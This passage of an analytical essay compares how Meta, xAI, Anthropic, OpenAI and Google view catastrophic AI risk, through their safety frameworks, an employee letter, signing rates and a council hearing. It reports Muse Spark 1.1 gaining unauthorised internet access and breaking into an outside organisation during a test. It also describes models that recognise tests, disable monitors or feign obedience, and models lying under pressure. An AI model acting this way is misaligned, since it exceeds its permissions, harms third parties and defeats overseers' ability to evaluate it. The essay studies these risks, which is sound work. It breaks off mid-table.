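Zuckerberg also said that Meta had committed to using most of its computing power to serve people, rather than "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and that other companies could do the same. This commitment addresses the danger that Hubinger, Pachocki and Christiano all fear most. However, "most" could still leave almost half of Meta's enormous computing power for automating research. Meta makes its money from products that billions of people use, so it might have divided its computing power this way even without safety concerns.

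### Zhao, Song and Yue

On 28 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an opinion piece by Zuckerberg (2026), *The AI Future Is for Everyone*. The employees' letter asking for tools to pace AI development appeared the same day, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it.

Zhao, who had joined from OpenAI in 2025, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and added a comment that frontier companies were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, and that this "will lead to unprecedented social and safety risks". LeCun had held nearly the opposite view of how close such AI was. Zhao gave no probability and didn't say what the safety risks were, so it is unclear whether he fears extinction or something much milder. Pachocki, who holds the same job at OpenAI, has been far more specific.

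Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, also signed. She wrote that two evaluations, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. She warned that this could enable large-scale cyberattacks without safeguards. Her example is closer to misuse than to an AI escaping human control.

Summer Yue, Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk, is the only one of the three who is clearly on the safety staff. Her signature matters because her job includes running the company's assessments of catastrophic risk. She wants governments to help develop the means for a coordinated slowdown, while her chief executive sees no need for companies to coordinate one. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want the means to slow down without wanting to use them yet, but they suggest different levels of trust in what companies will do on their own.

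Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, is publicly sceptical about such warnings. He doesn't work on safety, so his scepticism shows that Meta's technical staff disagree about them but reveals little about the views of Yue's team.

### Loss of control enters the safety framework

AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) dates Meta's first safety framework to February 2025. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. It did not cover loss of control, which Meta added in the longer version that replaced it in April 2026. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta also promised to publish reports on how it tests its advanced models and why it decides to release them.

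Meta's new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* counts a failure as loss of control only if people can't feasibly regain control. Meta looks for earlier failures that would have to happen first in many disaster scenarios, rather than trying to list every disaster that might follow.

One such failure is losing the ability to judge a model's safety before release. This could happen because AI research moves faster than the company can test, or because models behave differently when they recognise a test. The other is losing the ability to monitor a model in use, because the model disables the monitors or learns to look obedient when monitored. This approach is sensible because researchers can measure whether a model recognises tests long before anyone could measure the chance of a takeover.

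Meta assumes in a footnote that if people lost control in this sense, catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" when a system stopped performing as intended. Ten years earlier, Zuckerberg had said that machines would serve people by default.

The framework has three levels of risk: moderate, high and critical. A model is high-risk if releasing it could contribute substantially to one of the disasters Meta has described, and Meta promises not to release such a model until safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. A model is critical-risk if even continuing to develop it could contribute substantially to such a disaster, or if releasing it would enable a disaster that nothing else could, and Meta can't reduce that danger.

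In its 2025 policy, Meta said it would stop developing a critical-risk model until it could make the model less dangerous. The 2026 version replaces this with "Develop with Mitigations" and allows work to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Elsewhere Meta says the safeguards must bring the risk down to moderate, so the practical difference may be small. But outsiders can check a promise to stop more easily than a judgment about what is acceptable. Meta also promises to protect critical-risk models from theft only as far as this is "commercially practicable", which is a strange limit for its most dangerous category of models.

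Meta's hacking test is one of its stricter ones. A model gets ten attempts at each of a set of simple challenges, and one success counts as solving the challenge. If the model solves 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta rates it high-risk until the company has run harder tests. If all the challenges were equally difficult, a model that succeeded on only 13% of single attempts would reach that mark, so the test should catch most models that deserve a closer look.

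Meta's example for biological weapons is much weaker. A model whose risk is above moderate should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when people use known tricks to get around its safeguards. At the 40% rate, someone who tried three independent tricks would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Meta should demand more from more dangerous models, as it says it may.

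Refusals matter even less for open-weight models, because users can retrain a model not to refuse. Meta says it will test such models with this kind of retraining before release. It returned to publishing open-weight models on the day of Zuckerberg's August essay, when it released Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a home computer. A model that small is probably not very dangerous, but Meta can't take back a model once people have downloaded it.

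In April, Meta reported that Muse Spark, its most capable model at the time, lacked the autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk. On 5 August it disclosed that a later version, Muse Spark 1.1, had gained unauthorised internet access during a hacking test and broken into an outside organisation. Irregular, which ran the test for Meta, had failed to block internet access, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). The April finding was about an earlier model, so the incident does not refute it, and the incident was not loss of control as Meta defines it. But models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also attacked real organisations in similar circumstances, even though the three companies' leaders hold very different views of the danger.

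### Whose view decides

Zuckerberg in 2016, and LeCun for as long as he worked at Meta, could fairly be called dismissive of catastrophic AI risk. That description no longer fits the company's safety framework or its chief scientist. Zuckerberg is now harder to classify because he still rejects talk of doom and any joint slowdown, but accepts that AI could escape control and has never said how likely he thinks that is.

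Meta's view may have changed more through hiring than through persuasion. LeCun left before the new framework appeared, and nothing suggests that Zhao, Song or Yue ever shared his view. Zuckerberg is more likely to have changed his mind, though he would also have found it awkward to call superintelligence a distant fantasy while promising it to everyone.

The more worried people have limited power. Yue can ask for more testing or safeguards, but she reports to the Chief AI Officer, who also runs the process and has to approve each release. In his August essay, Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check that the company met them. That could give Yue allies outside management. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect those directors, so he would probably win any lasting disagreement with them.

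## xAI: a founder who states high risk and a company with little visible safety work

Elon Musk has repeatedly put the chance of an AI disaster at up to 20%, but xAI's written safeguards are thin, and the company has released a model that failed one of them. Meta is nearly the opposite, because Zuckerberg has never estimated the probability of a catastrophe but his company has published a fairly detailed account of how it would look for signs of one.

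### From "summoning the demon" to "enjoy the ride"

Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014 and called it a greater threat than nuclear weapons in 2018, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'*. In March 2023 he signed a Future of Life Institute open letter calling on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI about two weeks earlier. Because the company had no model yet, a pause would have done it little harm and given it time to catch up, so his signature is poor evidence of what he would give up for safety.

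In October 2024, while raising billions of dollars for xAI, Musk told an investment conference in Riyadh that AI was "most likely going to be great", with perhaps a "10% to 20%" chance "that it goes bad" (Fortune (2024)). He gave another estimate in the same range in March 2025, according to IBTimes UK. Senator Ted Cruz has said Musk told him there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI destroying humanity within five to ten years, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026).

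AI could "go bad" in ways other than destroying humanity within ten years, but Musk's statements, taken literally, imply almost no chance of a smaller or later disaster. More likely, he answers any question of this kind with 10% to 20%, as Amodei may do with 25%.

When he launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk again said that AI would most likely be good for humanity. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

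A year later, Musk sounded even more relaxed. The editor of The Economist reminded him of his 10% to 20% estimate and asked whether he had changed his mind. He answered that the risk was "not zero" but that he had decided to "look on the bright side", according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). When she asked again, he talked about the heat death of the universe. IBTimes UK reported that he had repeated his old estimate, but the number came from her question. He also predicted "an age of amazing abundance" by 2036, in which governments would pay everyone a "universal high income".

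In the same interview, Musk said that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years, just as chimpanzees could not be in charge of humans. Many safety researchers would consider that loss of control a catastrophe, and by that standard his estimate of the risk over the decade is above 50%, not 20%. He still expects abundance, so he must think that an AI nobody controls will probably treat people well.

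### Would a curious AI keep us?

He thinks so because he believes the AI would care about truth. At the Grok 4 launch he called truth-seeking the most important safety property for AI, and compared AI to a "super genius child" who will outsmart its parents but whom they can raise to be truthful and honourable (Engadget, 2025). He was still advertising Grok 4.5 as "maximally truth-seeking" in July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

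In 2023, when he was starting xAI, Musk argued that a truth-seeking AI would preserve humanity. An AI that wanted to understand the universe would be curious about humanity, he said, and would find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them.

Being interesting would protect people from a curious AI only if nothing else interested it more. An AI that wanted to understand physics might learn more by turning farmland into particle detectors than by watching farmers. A curious AI also wouldn't need all of us. It might learn most of what it wanted to know from records or a small sample of humanity, just as a pollster can find out what a country thinks by asking about a thousand people. And curiosity doesn't imply kindness, since biologists dissect animals that fascinate them.

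Musk's own comparison with chimpanzees weakens his argument. Humans find chimpanzees interesting enough to study, film and keep in zoos, but chimpanzees are endangered because we took their forests for other uses.

Truthfulness could help in a different way, because people could ask an honest AI what it was planning. That is a good reason to train for honesty, but it has nothing to do with curiosity. A curious AI might well deceive the people it was studying, as psychologists sometimes deceive their subjects.

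Musk also wants the AI to be honourable. If that is what protects us, xAI has to solve the same problem of value alignment that worries Pachocki. Around the time of the Grok 4 launch, Grok praised Hitler to users on X, and Musk explained that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". If so, a bad prompt could override whatever respect for truth xAI had taught it.

### Hendrycks and a very small team

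Dan Hendrycks, the best-known safety researcher connected with xAI, is an adviser rather than an employee. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and has advised xAI since 2023 for a salary of one dollar and no shares. That year he put his p(doom) above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier, and named the AI arms race as one of his concerns. He fears that race, in which xAI is competing, far more than Musk does. He has had some influence on how xAI tests its models, since he co-wrote the papers that introduced two of the main benchmarks xAI uses.

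The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that only two or three people had worked on AI safety at xAI for most of 2025. A month earlier, CNN had reported that three members of the safety team, which it described as already small, were leaving, including the head of product safety, Vincent Stark. One former employee told The Verge that safety was a dead organisation at xAI. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who did not work mainly on safety, had left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support safety research.

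These reports are reason to worry about the company's priorities, but they are little evidence of how likely its staff think a catastrophe is. The Post and CNN were mainly looking into sexualised images that Grok had made of real people. No prominent xAI researcher signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but in a team of two or three, one confidentiality agreement or one shy person could explain much of the silence. xAI said in its 2025 frameworks that it might publish a survey of its employees' views on the future of AI. Even a short survey would be better evidence than guesses about why people kept quiet.

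### A limit of one lie in two

xAI's February 2025 draft of a safety framework applied only to future models that were not yet in development, and promised an update within three months. The update took six.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control, and set one numerical limit for each. For malicious use, a model could answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. This looks stricter than Meta's example of refusing 80% of dangerous questions, although the two companies use different questions and one set may be much harder to refuse than the other.

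To assess the risk of loss of control, xAI used a test called MASK, which compares a model's answer to a question asked neutrally with its answer when pressed to lie. xAI would release a model if it was dishonest less than half the time, so one that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass. Lying under pressure is also only loosely related to loss of control, and xAI warned that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

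About a week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that xAI did not directly acknowledge breaking its own rule. The company's first excuse, that the model was weaker than Grok 4, is fair. Its second, that the model was meant for coding and not for general conversation, is less reassuring, because an AI that writes and runs code has more ways to escape control than one that only chats. Either excuse might justify an exemption, but the framework included none.

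xAI's December 2025 framework kept both limits, and repeated a promise to add more. xAI's framework of June 2026 contains no numerical limit at all. The company now promises to go ahead with a model only if its risks are "acceptable", and to carry out a full assessment at least once a year. It also takes hacking more seriously than in 2025, when it relied on basic refusals because its models were worse at hacking than a human professional. But nobody outside xAI can catch it breaking the new rule in the way they caught it with Grok Code Fast 1.

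In all three final versions, xAI calls loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". About three weeks after the latest version took effect, Musk told The Economist that humans probably wouldn't be in control by 2036.

### Safety reports, on time and late

xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) contrasts this with Musk's years of warnings about AI. Marks, at Anthropic, called the omission reckless. Hendrycks told critics that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the company had not published the results. xAI published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) six weeks after it released the model.

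Later that year xAI did better. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) are dated the days those models launched. But in July 2026 xAI launched Grok 4.5, its most capable model so far, and again published no card on the day, according to *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026). A card followed. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company may have broken California's AI transparency law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

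xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) came out promptly that August, and it is a substantial document. The company gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of the model, and they confirmed its own results on hacking. Some of its other reassurances are harder to accept. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology, and xAI concluded that it would give "limited actionable uplift" to someone already trained. When the test's designers tried it on expert virologists in 2025, the experts averaged about 22%, on questions from their own specialities. xAI says the model is below its safety thresholds, but the framework in force at the time doesn't state what they are.

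The card also describes AI research by AI as something to measure and encourage. xAI assigned an earlier version of Grok 4.6 to speed up its own chat service. In five hours the model worked through 297 possible improvements and proposed seven code changes. Three are now in use, and the service writes answers 1.5% faster and reads prompts 3.1% faster as a result. The gains are small, but this is an early form of recursive self-improvement.

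xAI reports two tests of the model's character alongside this work. One measures how often it gives up a correct answer to please a user. The other is a version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying, on which Grok 4.6 was dishonest 1.9% of the time. Because of that change, the result can't be compared with the old 50% limit. Neither test would reveal whether a model had sabotaged the research it was helping to automate.

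SpaceX's share prospectus is the other company document that might address catastrophic risk, but it drew attention for its warnings about risks to SpaceX's own business. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported in April 2026 that SpaceX had warned investors it might lose access to some markets because of investigations into xAI's sexually abusive imagery. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the company also named Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as risks and had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, some of which could come from complaints about Grok. Anthropic, by contrast, warned its investors about dangers to humanity.

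### Why a high estimate can go with little caution

A leader's response to a risk depends on how much he thinks his company can change it. Suppose one leader puts the risk at 20% but believes his company could lower it by at most 0.01 percentage points, while another puts it at 2% and believes careful work by his company would halve it. The second has at least a hundred times as much reason to spend money on safety, although his estimate of the risk is a tenth as high.

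Musk often talks as if AI development can't be stopped. "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't," he told The Economist. That belief would help explain why xAI has little visible safety work, but not why Musk wants rules for the industry. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he wants the leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, to have a week or two to inspect each other's models before release. In September 2026 he said that this should start as soon as possible (Cumhuriyet). Being unable to stop the industry also doesn't justify a company skipping tests on its own models.

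Musk may instead think that other people's AI is dangerous and that his own, trained to seek truth, is fairly safe. We would then expect him to test Grok lightly, worry publicly about everyone's models and keep control himself. He holds more than 80% of the votes in SpaceX, though he says this is to protect the plan for a colony on Mars. He would probably also be reluctant to let rivals delay Grok. He could show that he isn't by inviting them to inspect the next version before they agree to let xAI inspect theirs.

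Competitive pressure explains a small safety team better than it explains an unpublished report. Both missing reports were for major new models, which is consistent with a company cutting corners at its biggest launches. But according to Hendrycks, xAI had already done the tests on Grok 4, and publishing results takes few resources compared with training a model.

If Musk were insincere, I would expect his warnings to follow his interests, and they do so only partly. The 2023 letter suited a company that was behind, and he has sounded calmer since SpaceX sold shares to the public. The Economist says this optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". But he was warning about AI nine years before he founded xAI, and he gave his 10% to 20% estimate in Riyadh while he was looking for investors, when I would expect a cynic to have given a lower number.

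Musk's fatalism about the race, combined with trust in his own design, could explain most of this record. Laws that bind every company should help test which explanation is right, because a company that cuts corners on safety only to keep up with its rivals has less reason to do so once they all face the same rule. California's transparency law is such a rule, so if The Midas Project is right that xAI broke it with Grok 4.5, competition is a weaker excuse for xAI's conduct than it appears.

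## How the five responded to the same questions

Musk, who said 20%, Hassabis, who said "non-zero", and Zuckerberg, who gave no number, were responding to different questions. On a few occasions between 2023 and 2026, most or all of the five companies faced the same text, proposal or questioner. Comparisons from these occasions are fairer, although none of them measured beliefs about risk directly.

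### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote in a preamble that people could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped a short statement would help. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

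Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed. The Decoder noted that LeCun had not signed and that Meta was missing from the list. xAI was too new for its absence to mean much, and Musk had already signed the much more demanding March pause letter.

The statement separates Meta from the other three older companies, because Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it and so rejected LeCun's view that the fear of extinction was nonsense. But their signatures don't show which of the three was most afraid. Someone who put the risk of extinction at only 1% could still sign, because a 1% chance of losing eight billion people is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths.

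### Signing rates for the July 2026 letter

*Pacing the Frontier* is more useful because ordinary employees signed it as well as leaders. It requests pacing tools, but it also claims that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Anyone who signed presumably accepted at least that claim.

On the evening of 28 July, the day the letter came out, Andrew Trask counted the signatures from three companies and divided each count by the company's number of employees listed on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the figures on his blog, thezvi. The last column below adds the number of signatures each company would have had if staff at all three had signed at the same rate.

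| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Rate | Expected at the pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 232 |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 437 |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 426 |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 1,095 |

At the pooled rate for all three companies, Anthropic would have had about 232 signatures (5,567 × 1,095 ÷ 26,259). Its actual total was more than twice that. This comparison understates the gap, because Anthropic's own signatures raise the pooled rate. At the combined rate of the other two companies, about 2.7%, Anthropic would have had 148 signatures.

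Luck can't explain a difference this large. If each Anthropic employee had decided independently, with a 4.2% chance of signing, the total would usually have been within about 15 of 232. But colleagues forward letters to each other and notice who has signed, so a small difference between two companies can grow into a large one.

Trask got his totals by searching the letter's web page for each company's name, which counts some people twice, such as the signer whose entry reads "The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic". The totals in akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, also from 28 July, are slightly lower, at 533, 330 and 191. They would give rates of 9.6%, 3.2% and 1.9%, so the errors barely change the results.

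The staff numbers are less reliable, since LinkedIn depends on people keeping their profiles up to date. Still, Anthropic would need about 16,300 employees, nearly three times as many as LinkedIn showed, for its rate to fall to OpenAI's. The Google figure is the least reliable because Trask's staff count of 10,219 can cover only a small part of the company's workforce, yet anyone at Google could sign, and a security officer at Google Cloud did. The rate within Google DeepMind was therefore probably lower than 1.9%.

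A harder problem is that the companies employ different mixes of people. If only researchers signed letters like this one, and 20% of them signed wherever they worked, a company where half the staff are researchers would have a signing rate of 10%, and one where a sixth are researchers would have a rate of 3.3%. Those are almost exactly the rates at Anthropic and OpenAI, even though researchers at both companies hold the same views in this example. The real difference in staffing is probably smaller. Comparing signing rates among researchers alone would show how much of the gap staffing explains.

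Recruitment was also uneven. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, and Mowshowitz thinks the effort focused on senior people. The cause and the organisers' contacts might make a large difference to how many employees of each company sign. Earlier in 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Engadget counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google and the rest from OpenAI. Among those who signed the July letter, OpenAI's staff outnumbered Google's by 350 to 199.

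Google's staff are evidently willing to sign open letters, so their low signing rate in July isn't a sign of general reluctance. They may care more about military uses of AI than about automated research, or the people circulating the earlier letter may have known more people at Google.

Employees also got different signals from their companies. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Staff at those two companies could therefore sign without much fear of annoying their employer. This might explain part of Google's lower rate, but it is a poor explanation for the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei signed personally and is the only one of the five leaders among the first 20 names on the list, so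 some of his employees may have wanted to follow him.

Finally, the signing rate does not measure how many employees are worried, because signing does not require any particular estimate of the risk. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. Someone much more frightened could refuse to sign because the letter asked for too little.

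Despite these flaws, the figures are decent evidence that Anthropic's workforce is more concerned than OpenAI's. Counting errors are far too small to produce the gap, and Coxon described the same difference. The figures are weaker evidence of how much more concerned it is, and they can't show whether employees were already worried when they joined Anthropic or became worried there.

### Meta, xAI and the safety teams in the July letter

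Trask left out Meta and xAI. The copy by akrolsmir lists 1,134 signatures from the letter's first day, 62 of them from Meta. The total passed 1,200 the next day, according to Fortune (2026). Dividing 62 by Meta's whole workforce would be meaningless because most of its employees don't work on frontier AI. At the pooled rate of 4.2%, about 1,500 staff would produce 62 signatures. If Meta has more AI staff than that, which seems likely, their rate was below the pooled rate.

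Mowshowitz calls xAI the one company "conspicuously missing". Signers could hide their names and show only their employer, as someone at the French company Mistral did, so fear of exposure doesn't fully explain xAI's absence. But xAI is small enough that colleagues might have guessed who an anonymous signer was, and the organisers may not have known anyone there to ask.

The company-wide rates are also a poor guide to how safety staff responded. Only about 2% of the Google employees in Trask's count signed, but the signers included Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment there, as well as Krakovna, Shah, Nanda and Phuong. At Meta, at least eight of the 62 signers, including Yue, had job titles that mentioned alignment, preparedness, safety or frontier risk. Signers at Anthropic included Hubinger, Marks and Coxon, who resigned six weeks later.

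The safety teams may therefore be much more alike than the companies around them. To test this, we would need to know how many safety staff each company has and what share of them signed. If half of the safety staff at every company had signed, most of Anthropic's lead would come from its engineers, recruiters and salespeople, and the companies would differ mainly in how far concern has spread beyond their safety teams.

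### Amodei's essay and the four replies

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, and asked for more than the July signers had. He wrote that the industry had to make its models more capable at a slower rate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

His two main reasons were that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents could do. In a passage that appears in International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, he wrote that Anthropic had tried to find "a middle way" between not building the technology and building it recklessly. He now thought more prudence was necessary.

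Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work in its offices, with badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as its own risk assessment staff. Anthropic committed to this step whatever its rivals did. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Amodei wanted antitrust waivers for this, because competition law might otherwise stop rivals from agreeing to slow down. Third, governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian countries, including China.

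Amodei also explained why 2026 was different from 2023, when Musk and others had called for a pause. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes him as writing that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He is right about those models, but the reasoning in Anthropic's own 2023 plan implies that waiting for visible misbehaviour before slowing down is risky.

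Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. The next day he added that companies didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin the work, a bolder position than Amodei's on that point. In a post that Huamani quotes, he wrote that progress would still be rapid but that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be". According to Reuters, OpenAI also promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI.

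Hassabis said that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though the details needed work, and connected it to his own proposal for a standards body. Reuters reports that Google had announced in August that he would move from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind and become Alphabet's chief scientist. His agreement therefore commits Google DeepMind less than it would have a few months earlier. At a later summit in Dublin, he called the hacking incidents early warning signs and said they weren't very serious yet because the systems weren't powerful enough.

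Musk wrote only "Dario is right". As Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, he didn't commit to any specific policy. Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres, which gives him a reason to stay on good terms with Amodei, although Anthropic might need less computing power from him if it slowed down.

Zuckerberg was the only one of the five to reject a coordinated slowdown. He later rejected it again while saying that Meta had reached the frontier and was "already working" on what came next, according to Reuters' summary of a Financial Times report.

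Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed, but they may not share Amodei's estimate of the risk. Self-interest might explain Musk's agreement, since a slowdown helps whoever is behind to catch up. Meta had also been catching up and would have gained in the same way, but Zuckerberg still said no, which suggests that he sincerely dislikes the idea. His reply doesn't show whether he thinks the danger is smaller or trusts competition and the courts to deal with it.

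The companies' promises are more informative than whether their leaders agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let outsiders observe their work, which could embarrass the companies. Hassabis expressed support for the direction of the plan, and Musk gave a three-word response.

### Under oath in New York

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned four of the companies about the risks of AI. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, head of its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities in its models. OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff. All four testified under oath, and none would estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, concluded that no company there could "quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening", and called their answers "troubling at best", according to a CNBC report in Ya Libnan (2026).

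The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, did not know the probability and did not think it mattered whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dwyer said OpenAI should not train a model unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep the model under control.

It is reasonable to call all three of those probabilities too high, but the number still matters, because someone who thinks the risk is 1% might accept a year's delay to reduce it, while someone who thinks it is 20% might accept several decades. The promise about training is more useful because lawmakers can ask to see the case before OpenAI's next large training run. OpenAI may find that case difficult to make, given Pachocki's doubts about alignment and monitoring.

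Graham could have quoted his chief executive's 25%, or Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. Google's witness, Alice Friend, could have quoted Nanda's. They may have given no number because they were speaking for their companies, and a number given under oath could be used in a lawsuit. The hearing therefore shows how little a company will say officially about a risk that its staff discuss openly, but not which of the four is most worried.

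Former employees were less guarded. Coxon had given no probability when he resigned, but he now said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. He said this could end in extinction.

The companies differed in how willing they were to attend. Meta confirmed in late September that it would take part. Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them. xAI did not appear even after the council subpoenaed Musk's company, and Menin said she would take the matter to court. It is odd that Meta was the most willing and Anthropic was reluctant. Perhaps Meta has less to explain to a city council because its leader rejects talk of doom, while Anthropic's leader believes it.

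### How the order compares with the July safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) mainly covers what companies do, while signing rates and public replies mostly show what people think or are willing to say. For the July edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4.3 (a C+), OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65 (an F).

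Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rank in the same order as they did for signing rates. This could be chance, since two unrelated rankings of three companies would match one time in six. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI also disappears in existential safety, the area closest to this topic, which covers strategy, monitoring and research for controlling very advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+, Google DeepMind received a D, and Meta and xAI failed.

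Some indicators are based on what companies say, so the grades could partly repeat the comparison of public statements. The reviewers considered whether a company had endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, how it had engaged with safety regulation and whether it had completed the institute's own survey. All three indicators belong to the area called information sharing, and leaving that area out does not change the order of the companies. The published letter grades for the other five areas average about 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.3 for xAI.

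The institute is an advocacy group. When the grades came out, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. One of its reviewers, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 extinction statement, and another, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, which helped to organise the July letter. This doesn't show that the reviewers graded unfairly, and they sharply criticised Anthropic for abandoning its pledge to pause. But people with similar concerns helped to create the statement, the letter and the grades, and a company may do well on all three because it shares those concerns. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent results would be.

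xAI's grade needs particular caution. The company fell from fourth place to seventh in the same edition in which it first failed to return the survey, and reviewers can't give credit for safeguards they don't know about. They also found specific faults, though, including no data on how well its models could do AI research and no rule linking a failed test to a decision about release. All the evidence dates from before 4 June 2026, so it includes neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the pauses that followed.

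Whether Meta or xAI looks more concerned depends on the measure, so a single ranking of the five companies from most to least worried would hide this difference. xAI looks more concerned based on its leader's statements, since Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown and Zuckerberg rejected it. Meta looks more concerned based on conduct, since it has a better grade than xAI and sent a witness to New York, and dozens of its employees signed the July letter.

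| Company | 2023 extinction statement | July 2026 letter | Amodei's essay | New York hearing | July 2026 safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei signed | 546 signatures (9.8%); company endorsed it | Amodei wrote it and promised embedded evaluators | Came after subpoena threat; gave no figure | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Altman signed | 350 signatures (3.3%); company endorsed it | Altman agreed and matched the promise | Came after subpoena threat; gave no figure, but called even 1% unacceptable | C (2.28) |
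| Google DeepMind | Hassabis signed | 199 signatures across Google (1.9%) | Hassabis backed the direction | Google came after subpoena threat; gave no figure | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Missing from the list | 62 signatures; no reliable rate | Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown | Agreed to come in late September; gave no figure | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Too new to compare | "Conspicuously missing" | Musk agreed in three words | Absent despite a subpoena | F (0.65) |

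## Whether staff movement sorts the companies by belief

A much larger share of staff at Anthropic than at OpenAI or Google signed the July 2026 letter, but the signing rates don't show why. Worried people may have chosen Anthropic or left its rivals, or Anthropic's staff may have become worried after they joined. It's also possible that staff at all three companies are about equally worried, but those at Anthropic feel freer to say so.

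### Four causes and what each predicts

If staff at one company sound worried about AI and staff at another sound calm, the difference could have several causes. Each would produce a different pattern among the people who join, leave and stay.

| Cause of the gap | New hires | Leavers | Long-serving staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried people choose the worried company | More worried there from the first day | About as worried as those who stay | Keep the views they arrived with |
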